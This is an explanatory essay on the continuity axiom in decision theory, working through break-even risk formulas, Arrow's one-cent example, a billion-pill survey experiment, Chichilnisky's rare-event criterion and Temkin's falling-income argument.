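# When a finite gain outweighs a very small added risk of catastrophe

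## The claim and the arithmetic behind it

Decision theory is the study of how people should choose when they are unsure what their choices will lead to. Its standard rule is to multiply the value of each possible result of an act by its probability, add up the products, and choose the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this rule, expected utility theory, as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning how to pursue whatever ends one has.

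Many people resist one consequence of the rule. Suppose one outcome is even slightly better than a second, and a third is far worse than both, but only finitely worse. Then a person should accept a small enough risk of the third outcome to get the first instead of the second. This holds even if the third outcome is the person's own death or the end of humanity.

The derivation takes a few lines of algebra, and its conclusion is easy to misuse. It shows that there is some risk of catastrophe small enough for the finite gain to outweigh it. Someone facing a particular gamble needs to know whether its risk is that small, which can't be determined from the algebra alone.

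### Lotteries and utilities

A lottery, in the technical sense, is an option that leads to each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A bet on a coin toss is a lottery, and so is a drive to the shops if someone can assign probabilities to its possible outcomes. The expected value of a lottery is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a 20% chance of $10,000 and an 80% chance of nothing has an expected value of $2,000.

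Someone whose entire savings are $1,000 may reasonably refuse to stake them on that chance, because that $1,000 may matter more to them than each further $1,000 would. Decision theorists allow for this by replacing dollars with utilities, numbers that may rise more slowly than money, years or lives do. If losing everything has utility 0, keeping the $1,000 has utility 1 and ending up with $10,000 has utility 4, then the bet has an expected utility of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the utility of keeping the money.

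The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses three holidays to explain how these utilities are usually measured. A traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. The traveller compares Bangkok for certain with a lottery that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the chances are adjusted until the two options seem equally good. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The endpoints are arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has utility 4, and the proportions between the gaps stay the same.

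### The continuity axiom

The holiday method takes for granted that the traveller ranks lotteries by expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern offered a way to earn that assumption from simpler principles about preference. The modern version of their theorem has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
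- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves the first mixture better than the second.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

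A person's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries just as the person does.

Uyanik and Khan (2022), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, distinguish several conditions called "continuity" and observe that the kind concerned with mixtures of options is perhaps the most pervasive in decision theory. One condition of this kind is the Archimedean axiom. Ozbek (2023), in *Expected utility, independence, and continuity*, states it as follows: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture is worse than B. Both mixtures must give A and C some positive probability.

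The first half of the Archimedean axiom is the claim about catastrophe. However terrible C is, some lottery that contains a real chance of C is still better than B. In everyday terms, *The Archimedean axiom*, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, says that a person will accept a very small chance of a very bad outcome in return for some expected reward. The attitudes it lists that would make the axiom fail include extreme fear, extreme attachment to a symbolic value, and a fixed refusal to make any trade-off that involves chance.

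So the theorem cannot serve as a neutral argument for the claim, because anyone who uses it has already assumed the claim as a premise. The other three axioms do not imply continuity. Ozbek describes a person who compares lotteries by one utility function and consults a second only to break ties, which philosophers call lexical priority. These preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, yet no assignment of a single real number to each lottery can represent them. A person can therefore reject continuity without contradicting the other axioms, and many people seem inclined to. Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* refers to a widespread intuition against the full axiom. The intuition amounts to the judgement that some outcome is so bad that no probability of it, however small, is worth accepting for a small guaranteed gain.

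How much the claim asserts also depends on how one interprets utilities. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) distinguishes two views. One is that there are independent facts about how much better one outcome is than another, and that expected value theory operates on those facts. The other, which the paper associates with the philosopher John Broome, is that "how much better" is at best ambiguous until the theory defines it through comparisons between gambles.

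The difference matters when someone refuses every gamble that includes a chance of death. On the first view, a critic can reply that death is only finitely bad and that the person is wrong to treat it as infinitely bad. On the second view, this reply doesn't work, because "finitely bad" just means that the person would accept some gamble of this kind. The critic then needs a separate argument that the refusal is irrational. Defenders of the claim have tried to give one, mostly by pointing to risks that the same people accept every day.

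### The largest acceptable risk

Let A, B and C now stand for the values of the three outcomes. Declining the gamble gives B for certain. Accepting it gives A with probability 1 − p and the catastrophe C with probability p. Accepting is better in expectation when

(1 − p)A + pC > B.

Moving the terms around turns this into A − B > p(A − C). Write g for the gain, A − B, and L for the loss, B − C. The distance from A all the way down to C is g + L, so the condition becomes

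p < g/(g + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which the expected loss equals the expected gain. For the traveller, who has Bangkok and could gamble on Cardiff, g is 1/4 and L is 3/4, so the break-even risk is 1/4, the chance of Amsterdam at which the two options seemed equally good. On the scale from 1 to 5, the gain is 1 and the loss is 3, which again gives 1/4. The break-even risk depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, so changing the units of utility doesn't affect it.

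In a catastrophe, the loss is far larger relative to the gain. Let the gain be 1 and the loss 1,000,000. The break-even risk is then 1/1,000,001, just under one in a million. At a risk of one in two million, the gamble is worth about half a unit more than declining. At one in 500,000, it is worth about one unit less. When the loss is this much larger than the gain, g/L is a close enough approximation of the break-even risk for most purposes.

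The calculation so far assumes that declining the gamble is perfectly safe, and it hardly ever is. A person who turns down a dangerous job can still die in a traffic accident. Let r be the baseline risk, the probability of catastrophe that remains if the person declines, and let d be the amount by which accepting raises it. Since the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, set C at 0, which makes B equal to L and A equal to g + L. Declining is then worth (1 − r)L and accepting is worth (1 − r − d)(g + L). Accepting is better when

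d < (1 − r)g/(g + L).

With the same gain and loss, a baseline risk of 10% lowers the largest acceptable increase from about ten in ten million to about nine in ten million. A baseline risk of 50% lowers it to about five in ten million.

A higher background risk of catastrophe leaves less room for added risk, even though a person with less to lose might seem able to be bolder. The person benefits from the gain only if the background danger does not cause a catastrophe, which happens with probability 1 − r, while each bit of added risk still turns a chance of A into a chance of C, a loss of the full g + L. Among the cases where the background danger does not cause a catastrophe, the old threshold still applies, so the share that the gamble turns into catastrophe, d/(1 − r), must stay below g/(g + L).

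The formula assumes that the catastrophe is equally bad whatever causes it, and that the gain is worth nothing once the catastrophe has happened. The increase d is a net figure, so an act that introduces one danger while removing a larger one has a negative d. Acting then has a higher expected value than not acting, even if it brings no other benefit.

### Some risk, and this risk

The threshold g/(g + L) is above zero whenever the gain is above zero and the loss is finite, so for each such gain and loss there is a risk small enough to accept. It does not follow that there is one risk small enough to accept whatever the loss. The two statements differ only in the order of "for each" and "there is". Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

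The second statement fixes the risk before the loss is known, and it fails if losses can grow without limit. Suppose that someone proposes one in a billion as negligible in all circumstances, and that the gain is still 1. The gamble breaks even when the loss is (1 − p)/p, which is 999,999,999, and for any larger loss the risk is too high. Proposing a smaller risk only raises that threshold. If there were a worst possible loss, a risk small enough for that loss would be small enough for all of them. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that such a limit exists for many kinds of harm. They point out that extra years of bad life do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

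This is why the claim alone does not justify any particular gamble. Suppose that a catastrophe is a million times as bad as some improvement is good, and that engineers can show only that the risk is below one in 10,000. The break-even risk is about one in a million, a hundred times smaller than that bound. The true risk may be below break-even, but the engineers have not shown that it is, and the claim that some risk would be acceptable does not help them show it. The size of the loss needs to be estimated just as carefully, because if the catastrophe turns out to be a thousand times worse than supposed, the acceptable risk is about a thousand times smaller.

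### "Infinitesimal" and "dominate"

Loosely stated, the claim is that a finite gain "dominates" an "infinitesimal" risk of catastrophe. Both words have technical meanings that don't fit the claim.

In Wenmackers's *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, a number is infinitesimal if its absolute value is smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. Zero is the only real number that meets this condition. One in a billion is not infinitesimal, because it is larger than one in two billion, and even one in 10^100 fails for the same reason. Standard probability theory uses only real numbers, so it does not allow positive infinitesimal probabilities. Mathematicians who want them can use the hyperreal numbers, an extension of the reals that Abraham Robinson made rigorous in the 1960s.

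True infinitesimals are useful for events that are possible but have probability zero on the standard account. A dart that lands on a line must hit some point, though the standard probability of hitting any given point is zero. Similarly, *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) describes an endless series of coin tosses that will almost certainly, but not necessarily, come up tails at some stage. Hofweber and Schindler (2018) explain that every real-valued probability measure has a hyperreal replacement that is infinitely close to it and gives probability zero only to the impossible event. Hammond (1997), in *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games*, extends expected utility to infinitesimal probabilities by setting out axioms for preferences that combine them with ordinary real-valued utilities.

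If a risk of catastrophe were literally infinitesimal, the problem in the previous section would disappear. For any finite gain g and loss L, g/(g + L) is a positive real number, so it exceeds 1/n for some positive integer n. An infinitesimal risk is smaller than every 1/n, so the same risk would be small enough for any finite loss, and nobody would have to estimate anything. But writers who describe a risk of death or extinction as infinitesimal usually mean that it is extremely small, and an extremely small risk still has to be compared with g/(g + L). The literal reading would also weaken the claim, because a person could accept every infinitesimal risk of catastrophe and still refuse every risk with a positive real probability. The continuity axiom excludes that attitude.

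In decision theory, one option dominates another when it is at least as good in every possible case and better in at least one, so dominance doesn't depend on probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. Without it, the walk is very comfortable if the weather stays dry and miserable if it rains, while with it the walk is comfortable either way. Neither option dominates, because each is better in one kind of weather. A gamble on catastrophe has the same structure as leaving the umbrella at home, because the person would have done better to decline if the catastrophe happens. The accurate word for the claim is "outweigh", meaning that the gain multiplied by its probability is greater than the loss multiplied by its probability.

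### The converse claim

So far the gain and the loss have stayed fixed while the risk shrinks. One can also ask whether a large enough gain will always outweigh a fixed risk. People often confuse the two ideas because both pair small probabilities with large values. But they depend on different conditions, and someone can accept the first while rejecting the second.

Rearranging the break-even condition shows how large the gain would have to be:

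g > pL/(1 − p).

With a loss of 1,000,000 and a risk of one in a thousand, any gain above about 1,001 is enough. The same formula applies to large risks. If the chance of catastrophe is 999 in 1,000, a gain of a little over 999 million is enough. The converse claim, in its full form, therefore implies that near-certain catastrophe is worth risking if the gain is large enough.

Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, which they define as the claim that for any finite payoff, however good, and any positive probability, however tiny, some larger finite payoff at that probability is better than the first payoff for certain. They show that under expected value theory, recklessness holds exactly when the value of payoffs has no upper limit. Without a limit, for any probability p, some payoff is worth more than 1/p times the certain one, so its value multiplied by p is still greater than the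 value of the certain payoff. If value is limited, no such payoff exists when the certain payoff is good enough and p is small enough.

The original claim doesn't require unbounded value. Suppose that utility has a ceiling 100 units above the present state, and that the catastrophe is still a loss of 1,000,000. No gain can then justify a risk of one in 1,000, because even a perfect outcome would justify a risk of at most 100/1,000,100, or one in 10,001. Yet a gain of 1 still justifies any risk below one in 1,000,001. Close to the ceiling, where a further improvement might add only a thousandth of a unit, the acceptable risk drops to about one in a billion, but it never reaches zero. A ceiling on utility therefore lets someone avoid recklessness, but it doesn't help someone who thinks that no risk of death, however small, is worth running for a trivial gain.

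## One cent, a billion pills and the risk of death

The best-known test of the continuity axiom comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who compared three actions in *Exposition of the theory of choice under uncertainty* (1966). The first brings one cent with no risk to life, the second brings nothing with no risk, and the third brings one cent with an exceedingly small probability of death. The first is clearly better than the second. If continuity holds, the third is also better than the second once the probability is small enough, so a person should accept some nonzero chance of dying to gain one cent.

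Arrow granted that this "may sound outrageous at first blush" but thought a little reflection would show it to be reasonable. He wrote that the probability may be 10^-6 or 10^-10, which is inconceivably small. He added that hardly anyone would object if the prize were a billion dollars, and that there is no discontinuity between one cent and a billion dollars. He called continuity a "harmless simplification" that is almost inevitable in formalising any real problem. Uyanik and Khan, who quote the passage, think the issue depends on perception and on differences people can barely notice. Arrow mentioned one possible exception, that salvation might be worth infinitely more than any earthly reward, but he left it outside the scope of economics.

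The comparison with a billion dollars is the stronger of his two points. Someone who would take a small risk for a billion dollars but none for a cent has to accept that their answer changes at some sum in between. That isn't absurd, since a billion dollars can buy medical care and a cent can't, but it would be odd if one extra cent made a great difference to the risks worth taking. The philosopher Larry Temkin later built an argument on a similar series of small steps.

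### Crossing the street

Arrow's example is one form of a standard objection to continuity. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) say in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* that practically any decision theory textbook mentions it, and cite R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 textbook as an example. The objection rests on the anti-continuity judgement, the widespread intuition that some outcomes are too bad to risk at all for a small gain.

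Defenders of continuity often reply that people do run such risks, for example when they cross a busy street to hunt for a bargain or drive without bothering to put on a seat belt. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that continuity is meant as a requirement of rationality, so its defenders have to show that people who refuse these risks as not worth taking are being unreasonable. The fact that other people take them shows at most that accepting the risks is reasonable too.

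This rejoinder seems logically right, but it helps only people who consistently live by the anti-continuity judgement, and it is hard to find anyone who does. Someone who crosses the street for a bargain can't also say that no risk of death is worth a small gain.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also consider a person who receives a million separate offers of one dollar, each with a one-in-a-billion risk of death. Refusing them all means giving up a million dollars to avoid a total risk of about one in 1,000. They reply that a decision can be reasonable in isolation even if it would be unreasonable as a general policy. This may justify refusing an offer that comes once in a lifetime, but people encounter small gains that carry small risks every day.

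*VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, makes the objection with an even more trivial gain. If a person prefers green socks to red ones, continuity implies that they would give up some small but nonzero probability of immortality for the green ones. The essay denies that rationality requires this. It suggests lexical priority instead, with one utility function for momentous things such as immortality and extinction, and a second for things like socks and ice cream, used only to break ties in the first.

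Lexical priority lets a person prefer green socks without risking anything important for them, but according to the essay, this second function would almost never affect what the person does. Almost any choice might make some difference to a person's chance of immortality, so the person should usually keep thinking about that instead of about socks. The most plausible exception in the essay is someone bidding in one of two simultaneous online auctions for socks, who runs out of time before working out which colour is better for living forever. Someone who strictly followed the rule would leave a cent on the pavement if picking it up added anything at all to the risk of death.

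### The price of a small risk

Whether a risk of death is small enough to accept for a cent depends on how bad death is compared with losing a cent. Economists make this comparison using the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money against small changes in their own risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Researchers infer this value from people's choices about jobs, housing, transport and self-protection, or ask people in surveys.

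The value of a statistical life measures the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. The same rate need not hold for large risks, and the figure is not a price for which anyone would agree to die. The textbook chapter *Life and Death Choices* describes two choices involving certain death. In one, a robber with a gun takes $1,000 from a victim, which shows only that the victim will pay at least $1,000 to stay alive. In the other, a benefactor offers $10 billion in return for a person's life, an offer many people would refuse at any price.

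Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011), in *Valuing life*, cite an official value of $5.5 million per life, which the US Environmental Protection Agency used in 2004, and a usual range of $1.7 million to $7 million in the research literature. Allowing for inflation since then, $10 million is a reasonable round number.

If death counts as a loss of $10 million, a one-in-a-billion risk of death carries an expected loss of one cent, because 10,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.01. This is the break-even risk in Arrow's example, where the gain is one cent. His two "inconceivably small" probabilities lie on opposite sides of it. At a risk of 10^-10, the expected loss is a tenth of a cent, so the cent is worth taking. At 10^-6, it is $10, a thousand times the gain. Both probabilities are too small to imagine, so imagination is a poor guide to which one a person should accept.

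### The pill experiment

People might refuse the offer just because a cent is too little money to care about. The economists Olivier Chanel and Graciela Chichilnisky reported an experiment with a much larger prize, and the journal version of their paper appeared in *Ecological Economics* in 2013.

In February 1998 an email asked the members of a French research centre in quantitative economics to imagine a billion identical pills, one of which contained a poison that was sure to kill. Anyone who swallowed a pill and survived would receive one million French francs (€152,450), tax-free. Chanel and Chichilnisky put this at $220,000, although it is about $169,000 at the 1998 exchange rate they give. Of the 64 people who answered, 33 said they would refuse and 31 said they would take a pill.

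The same question was asked again in January 2009, and 120 people answered. They were 57 of the original 64 and 63 newer members of the centre. Of the 120, 77 (64%) refused, compared with 52% in the first round. Among the 57 who answered twice, 12 changed from yes to no and three from no to yes. Nine of these 15 had had children between the two rounds. One explained that, with two children, they did not want to add any risk, "however tiny it may be".

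If utility rises in proportion to money, anyone who refuses €152,450 for a one-in-a-billion risk of death values their life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times world output in 1998. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth one cent, and the offer was about 17 million times as large.

Ignorance of probability can't easily explain these answers, since 84% of the participants had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics. Sex, age, income, position and parenthood didn't predict who would refuse in either round. Chanel and Chichilnisky suggest that those who refused concentrated on the frightening event and ignored its probability. In 2009 they asked participants to rate several influences on their answers from 0 to 5. Participants' opinions about this type of issue received the highest average, 2.15, just ahead of how they perceived the probability,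 at 2.01. Some people may therefore have been rejecting the idea of gambling with their lives for money, without weighing this particular gamble.

The answers are hypothetical, since nobody took a pill or received any money. Chanel and Chichilnisky defend them by citing a review of 74 experiments, in which the behavioural economist Colin Camerer and the psychologist Robin Hogarth found that larger payments usually left average performance unchanged. They argue that payment matters mainly when a task demands great mental effort or gives people a reason to lie. Their participants were volunteers who spent five minutes answering a colleague's question, which they probably found interesting. This is a fair reason to think that people answered sincerely. But performance in a laboratory is very different from a decision about one's own death, and people can be sincerely wrong about what they would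 do if actually offered a million francs.

The answers show that many people who understand probability find the trade unacceptable when they consider it. But the question named only one sum, so we can't tell the smallest sum each person would accept. Three people said the amount was not big enough, and another would have said yes if close to absolute poverty. Such answers are compatible with continuity.

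Someone who refuses a pill when one in a billion is poisoned might also accept it at one in a trillion, so a single refusal doesn't show that they would refuse at every probability. Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, report that some participants would not have taken a pill whatever the odds, but they don't say how many. Only these participants clearly express the anti-continuity judgement, so we can't estimate from the experiment how common such people are.

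### Could caution explain the refusals?

The €152 trillion figure depends on the assumption that each extra euro is worth as much as the last. Blasco and Chichilnisky drop that assumption. They treat a life as an amount of wealth, add the prize to it, and look for a utility function that levels off quickly enough to make a person indifferent between taking a pill and refusing it.

One function that works is −e^(−γx), where x is wealth and γ controls how quickly utility levels off. With γ at about 0.000003, a person whose life is worth $7 million would be equally willing to accept or refuse the offer of $220,000. Functions of this kind also give sensible results for small bets. With γ at 0.00001, a coin toss that pays either $100 or $200 is worth $149.98, just below its average payoff of $150. Blasco and Chichilnisky conclude that risk aversion could explain some of the refusals without requiring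 an absurd value of life.

However, the same function gives absurd results for ordinary dangers. With the value of γ that fits a $7 million life, a person would demand about $3.1 million to accept a one-in-100,000 risk of death. At a value of a statistical life of $7 million, that risk is worth $70. The $7 million in the function is the amount of wealth equivalent to a life, and the person still trades money for small risks at a far higher rate.

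So expected utility theory can accommodate any single refusal, because it sets no limit on how bad death may be. The difficulty arises when the same person accepts other risks for much less. One participant changed from no to yes in 2009, explaining that they took much bigger risks in everyday life for smaller rewards. This is the street-crossing defence, and it works better here than against Arrhenius and Rabinowicz because it shows someone that two of their own choices are inconsistent.

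### Refusal at every probability

No amount of caution can make expected utility theory fit someone who refuses at every probability. Write u(prize) for the utility of surviving with the money, u(now) for the utility of living on without it, and u(death) for the utility of dying. If more money is better, u(prize) is greater than u(now), perhaps only slightly. In these terms, the break-even risk is

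(u(prize) − u(now)) / (u(prize) − u(death)).

The break-even risk is above zero because the top of the fraction is above zero and the bottom is finite, however low u(death) is. If the pile of harmless pills keeps growing, the risk eventually falls below that level, and the person should then take a pill.

Greater risk aversion lowers the break-even risk but never brings it to zero. In one of Blasco and Chichilnisky's examples, a person whose life is worth $2 million is so risk-averse that one lethal pill in a billion is far too many. The same person would still take a pill if one in ten trillion were lethal.

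The argument depends on two assumptions that someone might reject. One is that the prize would improve the person's life. A participant who changed from yes to no had married and had twins since the first round, and described being "fully happy" and wanting nothing more. If that was literally true, u(prize) equals u(now), so the person gives up no gain by refusing, and refusing at every probability is consistent with expected utility theory.

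The other assumption is that u(death) is finite. Setting it at minus infinity makes every option that carries a chance of death unacceptable, not only the pills. Crossing a quiet road and crossing a minefield would both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the theory could not rank them. Chanel and Chichilnisky reject this approach as ad hoc and note that utilities without a lower limit bring back the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble has infinite expected value although people would pay only a modest sum to play it.

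### Chichilnisky's two-part criterion

Chichilnisky (2009), in *The topology of fear*, keeps utilities finite and changes the rule for combining them. She traces the trouble to an axiom that Arrow called monotone continuity. Under this axiom, if one option is better than another, it remains better when the outcomes of both change in some event, provided the event is remote enough. Chichilnisky proves that a ranking satisfies the axiom exactly when it is insensitive to rare events, in a sense she defines precisely. She considers such insensitivity a poor model of rational people, who may respond strongly to a catastrophe even when it is very unlikely.

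She therefore requires sensitivity to rare events, along with sensitivity to frequent events and a different kind of continuity. The rankings that meet these conditions all have two parts:

W = λ × (expected utility) + (1 − λ) × (value in the rare event).

The weight λ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and may differ from person to person. The second part doesn't shrink as the rare event becomes less probable. The fully general statement requires some advanced mathematics, but Chanel and Chichilnisky say that with finitely many choices the criterion resembles a mixture of expected utility and maximin, which judges each option by its worst outcome.

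Blasco and Chichilnisky apply it to the pill. They value a life at $3 million and the prize at $220,000, let utility rise in proportion to money, and count the prize even if the person dies, as if it went to the heirs. As the probability of death approaches zero, the value of taking a pill approaches

λ × 3,220,000 + (1 − λ) × 220,000 = λ × 3,000,000 + 220,000.

Declining is worth 3,000,000, so taking a pill can be better only if λ is above 2,780,000/3,000,000, or about 0.93. A person with a lower λ refuses however low the probability is, and a person with a higher λ accepts if it is low enough.

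The cut-off for λ is 1 minus the ratio of the prize to the value of life. For a prize of one cent it is about 0.999999997, so a person who puts almost any weight on the rare event would reject Arrow's offer. The same person may still accept some risk for a billion dollars, which is the pattern Chichilnisky wants to explain. With λ at 0.9, the person would accept a small enough risk for any prize above $300,000, but no risk at all for a prize below that.

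This also offers an answer to Arrow's point about going from one cent to a billion dollars. The largest acceptable risk is only about one in 2.7 million for a prize of $300,001, and it rises gradually with the prize, so there is a threshold but no extra cent makes a dramatic difference.

Chichilnisky's criterion fits the experiment, but this is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. The criterion can describe someone who refuses at every probability, which expected utility theory can't. But because each person may have a different λ, it can also describe people who accept and people who refuse only at some probabilities, so hardly any answer to the pill question would have counted against it.

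### When declining is also risky

The worked example assumes that a person who declines the pill is certain to live. Chichilnisky herself writes that a small chance of dying from a medicine may be better than leaving an otherwise incurable cancer untreated. In that case, death is possible whichever option the patient chooses, so the possibility of death alone is no reason to reject the medicine.

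Healthy people face a milder version of the same situation. Someone with a one-in-1,000 chance of dying within a year runs a one-in-a-billion risk of dying about every 32 seconds, roughly the time it takes to read the question about the pills.

Let q be the baseline risk of death and d the risk that the pill adds, and take λ to be 0.9, low enough to rule out the pill when declining is safe. Suppose that the second part of the criterion looks at the worst outcome of each option. For declining, that is death without the prize, worth 0. For accepting, it is death with the prize, worth 220,000. The two options are then worth:

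- **Declining:** 0.9 × (1 − q) × 3,000,000.
- **Accepting:** 0.9 × [(1 − q − d) × 3,000,000 + 220,000] + 0.1 × 220,000.

Subtracting the first from the second leaves 220,000 − 2,700,000 × d. The baseline risk q cancels out, so the result is the same for any q above zero. Accepting is better whenever d is below about 8.1%, and a risk of one in a billion is far below that. Under expected utility alone, with the same values, the limit is only about 7.3%. The criterion was meant to correct expected utility, but here it is slightly less cautious, because the added risk affects only the part with a weight of 0.9. If the prize is lost when the person dies, the worst outcomes are equal and the criterion agrees exactly with expected utility.

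Chichilnisky could avoid this result by reading the second part differently. In Blasco and Chichilnisky's mathematical version, that part counts only outcomes in a fixed set of circumstances, those in which the person picks the lethal pill. A fatal heart attack falls outside that set, so declining keeps its full value in the second part, and the criterion still rules out the pill.

But on this reading the extra weight applies to one way of dying, and the axioms don't determine which way that should be. Someone who gives extra weight to death from a poisoned pill, but not from a heart attack or traffic accident, needs a reason for the difference. If they give it to death from any cause, they are back to the first calculation, in which the pill is worth taking.

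## An income that falls one dollar at a time

Arrow defended continuity by moving gradually from a prize of one cent to a prize of a billion dollars. In 2001 Larry Temkin kept the prize small and varied the loss instead. He imagined a series of possible yearly incomes that starts above $1 million and falls one dollar at a time to zero. No single step makes much difference to anyone, but together they take a person from wealth to ruin.

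Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe two intuitions about this series. The first is that a large enough chance of gaining a dollar justifies a small risk of losing one. For example, someone with $500,000 a year could reasonably risk dropping to $499,999 for a good chance of $500,001. The second is the anti-continuity judgement applied to ruin, which says that someone with $1,000,000 a year should not run any risk of losing it all for one more dollar.

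Temkin argued that these intuitions conflict if we accept two standard principles about lotteries. Stated carefully, his argument has three premises:

- **Small-step continuity:** for any three neighbouring incomes in the series, some lottery between the highest and the lowest is exactly as good as the middle one.
- **Substitution:** replacing a prize in a lottery by an equally good prize or lottery leaves the lottery equally good.
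- **Transitivity:** if x is exactly as good as y, and y is exactly as good as z, then x is exactly as good as z.

Temkin thought substitution was at least as hard to deny as transitivity. He compared it to the rule in mathematics that if x = y, either can replace the other in a formula. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that the comparison is misleading because two equal numbers are the same number, while two equally good prizes can be very different, which leaves open whether they contribute equally to a lottery.

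### A proof that assumed its conclusion

Temkin's own proof gives each income a value V and applies small-step continuity in the form of an equation:

V($1,000,000) = p × V($1,000,001) + (1 − p) × V($999,999).

He then wrote a similar equation for V($999,999), substituted it into the first, and continued down the series until ruin appeared on the right-hand side.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call the proof fatally flawed. The equation treats a lottery's value as its expected value, which presupposes expected utility theory, and that theory already includes continuity. Any number between two others is a weighted average of them. For example, 7 equals 5/8 × 10 + 3/8 × 2. If $1,000,001, $1,000,000 and ruin had values of 10, 7 and 2, then a lottery with a 5/8 chance of $1,000,001 and a 3/8 chance of ruin would be exactly as good as $1,000,000, regardless of the incomes in between.

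### The repaired proof

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found a proof that doesn't assume expected utility theory. It uses five outcomes, a, b, c, d and e, ordered from best to worst. The lottery (a, p, c) gives a with probability p and c otherwise, so p is now the chance of the better prize. The symbol ≈ means "exactly as good as". The probabilities p, p′ and p″ are all strictly between 0 and 1.

1. b ≈ (a, p, c), by small-step continuity.
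2. c ≈ (b, p′, d), by small-step continuity.
3. d ≈ (c, p″, e), by small-step continuity.
4. (b, p′, d) ≈ (b, p′, (c, p″, e)), by substitution, since line 3 allows (c, p″, e) to replace d.
5. c ≈ (b, p′, (c, p″, e)), by transitivity from lines 2 and 4.
6. (a, p, c) ≈ (a, p, (b, p′, (c, p″, e))), by substitution, since line 5 allows the longer lottery to replace c.
7. b ≈ (a, p, (b, p′, (c, p″, e))), by transitivity from lines 1 and 6.

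The lottery in line 7 leads to e, the worst outcome, only if the person misses the better prize three times in a row. The probability of e is therefore (1 − p)(1 − p′)(1 − p″), which is above zero because each factor is above zero.

Suppose the five outcomes are incomes of $80,000, $60,000, $40,000, $20,000 and nothing, and the person values every dollar equally. Each middle income is then as good as an even chance of the incomes just above and below it, so p, p′ and p″ are all 1/2. By line 7, $60,000 for certain is as good as a lottery with a 1/2 chance of $80,000, a 1/4 chance of $60,000, a 1/8 chance of $40,000 and a 1/8 chance of nothing, which also pays $60,000 on average. A more cautious person might demand a 90% chance of the better prize at each step. The chance of ending up with nothing would then be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

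The proof uses only the order of the outcomes, so it works even though these $20,000 steps are not small. It also works for a series of any length, since each additional outcome adds one more lottery to the chain. Small steps still matter because they make continuity between neighbouring outcomes plausible.

### From a chain of lotteries to a single risk

Line 7 falls slightly short of the continuity axiom. The axiom compares b with a simple lottery between a and e, but the lottery in line 7 can also end in b or c. K. K. Jensen closed this gap in 2012 by showing, as Stefánsson reports the result, that continuity between neighbours, independence and transitivity together imply the full continuity axiom.

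In the numerical example, on the same scale, $60,000 is as good as a 3/4 chance of $80,000 and a 1/4 chance of nothing, and $40,000 is as good as an even chance of $80,000 or nothing. Replacing the chances of $60,000 and $40,000 in line 7 with these lotteries raises the risk of ending up with nothing from 1/8 to 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/4, which is the break-even risk for a gain of $20,000 against a loss of $60,000.

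The difference is enormous in Temkin's long series. Suppose it runs from $1,000,001 down to zero and p is 1/2 at every step. A person who has $1,000,000 and accepts the chain of lotteries ends up with nothing only if they lose a million fair coin tosses in a row, which has a probability of about one in 10^301,030. Half the time the chain ends at the first toss with $1,000,001, and in most other cases it ends within a few dollars of that.

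The chain refutes the view that no risk of ruin, however small, is worth running for a dollar. But a person could accept the chain and still refuse every risk of ruin that anyone could ever measure. Jensen's result guarantees that some simple lottery between $1,000,001 and ruin is as good as $1,000,000. It doesn't determine how large the risk in that lottery is, because ranking the outcomes doesn't show how far apart they are in value.

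The break-even risk depends on how the outcomes are valued. If utility rises in proportion to dollars, the gain is 1 and the loss is 1,000,000, as in the earlier example of a catastrophe, so the break-even risk is again one in 1,000,001. If utility rises with the square root of income, the break-even risk falls to about one in two million.

People who accept expected utility theory don't need the proof, because this short calculation is enough. The proof challenges people who reject continuity when the loss is ruin but hope to keep the rest of the theory, including continuity between neighbouring incomes. It shows that they have to give up something else as well.

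### An infinite drop

They could deny that a series of small steps ever leads from wealth to ruin. A finite number of finite losses adds up to a finite loss, so if ruin is infinitely worse than wealth, at least one step must be an infinite drop, and small-step continuity would not apply to that step. Lexical priority has much the same effect.

Some series may contain such a drop. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give the example of an afterlife in which a person goes either to heaven or to hell, with nothing in between. But it is hard to believe that any single dollar of income could make an infinite difference. People spend money on food, housing, entertainment and travel, and they trade these off against one another even though some matter more than others. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz conclude that Temkin may be right that small steps can lead all the way to disaster.

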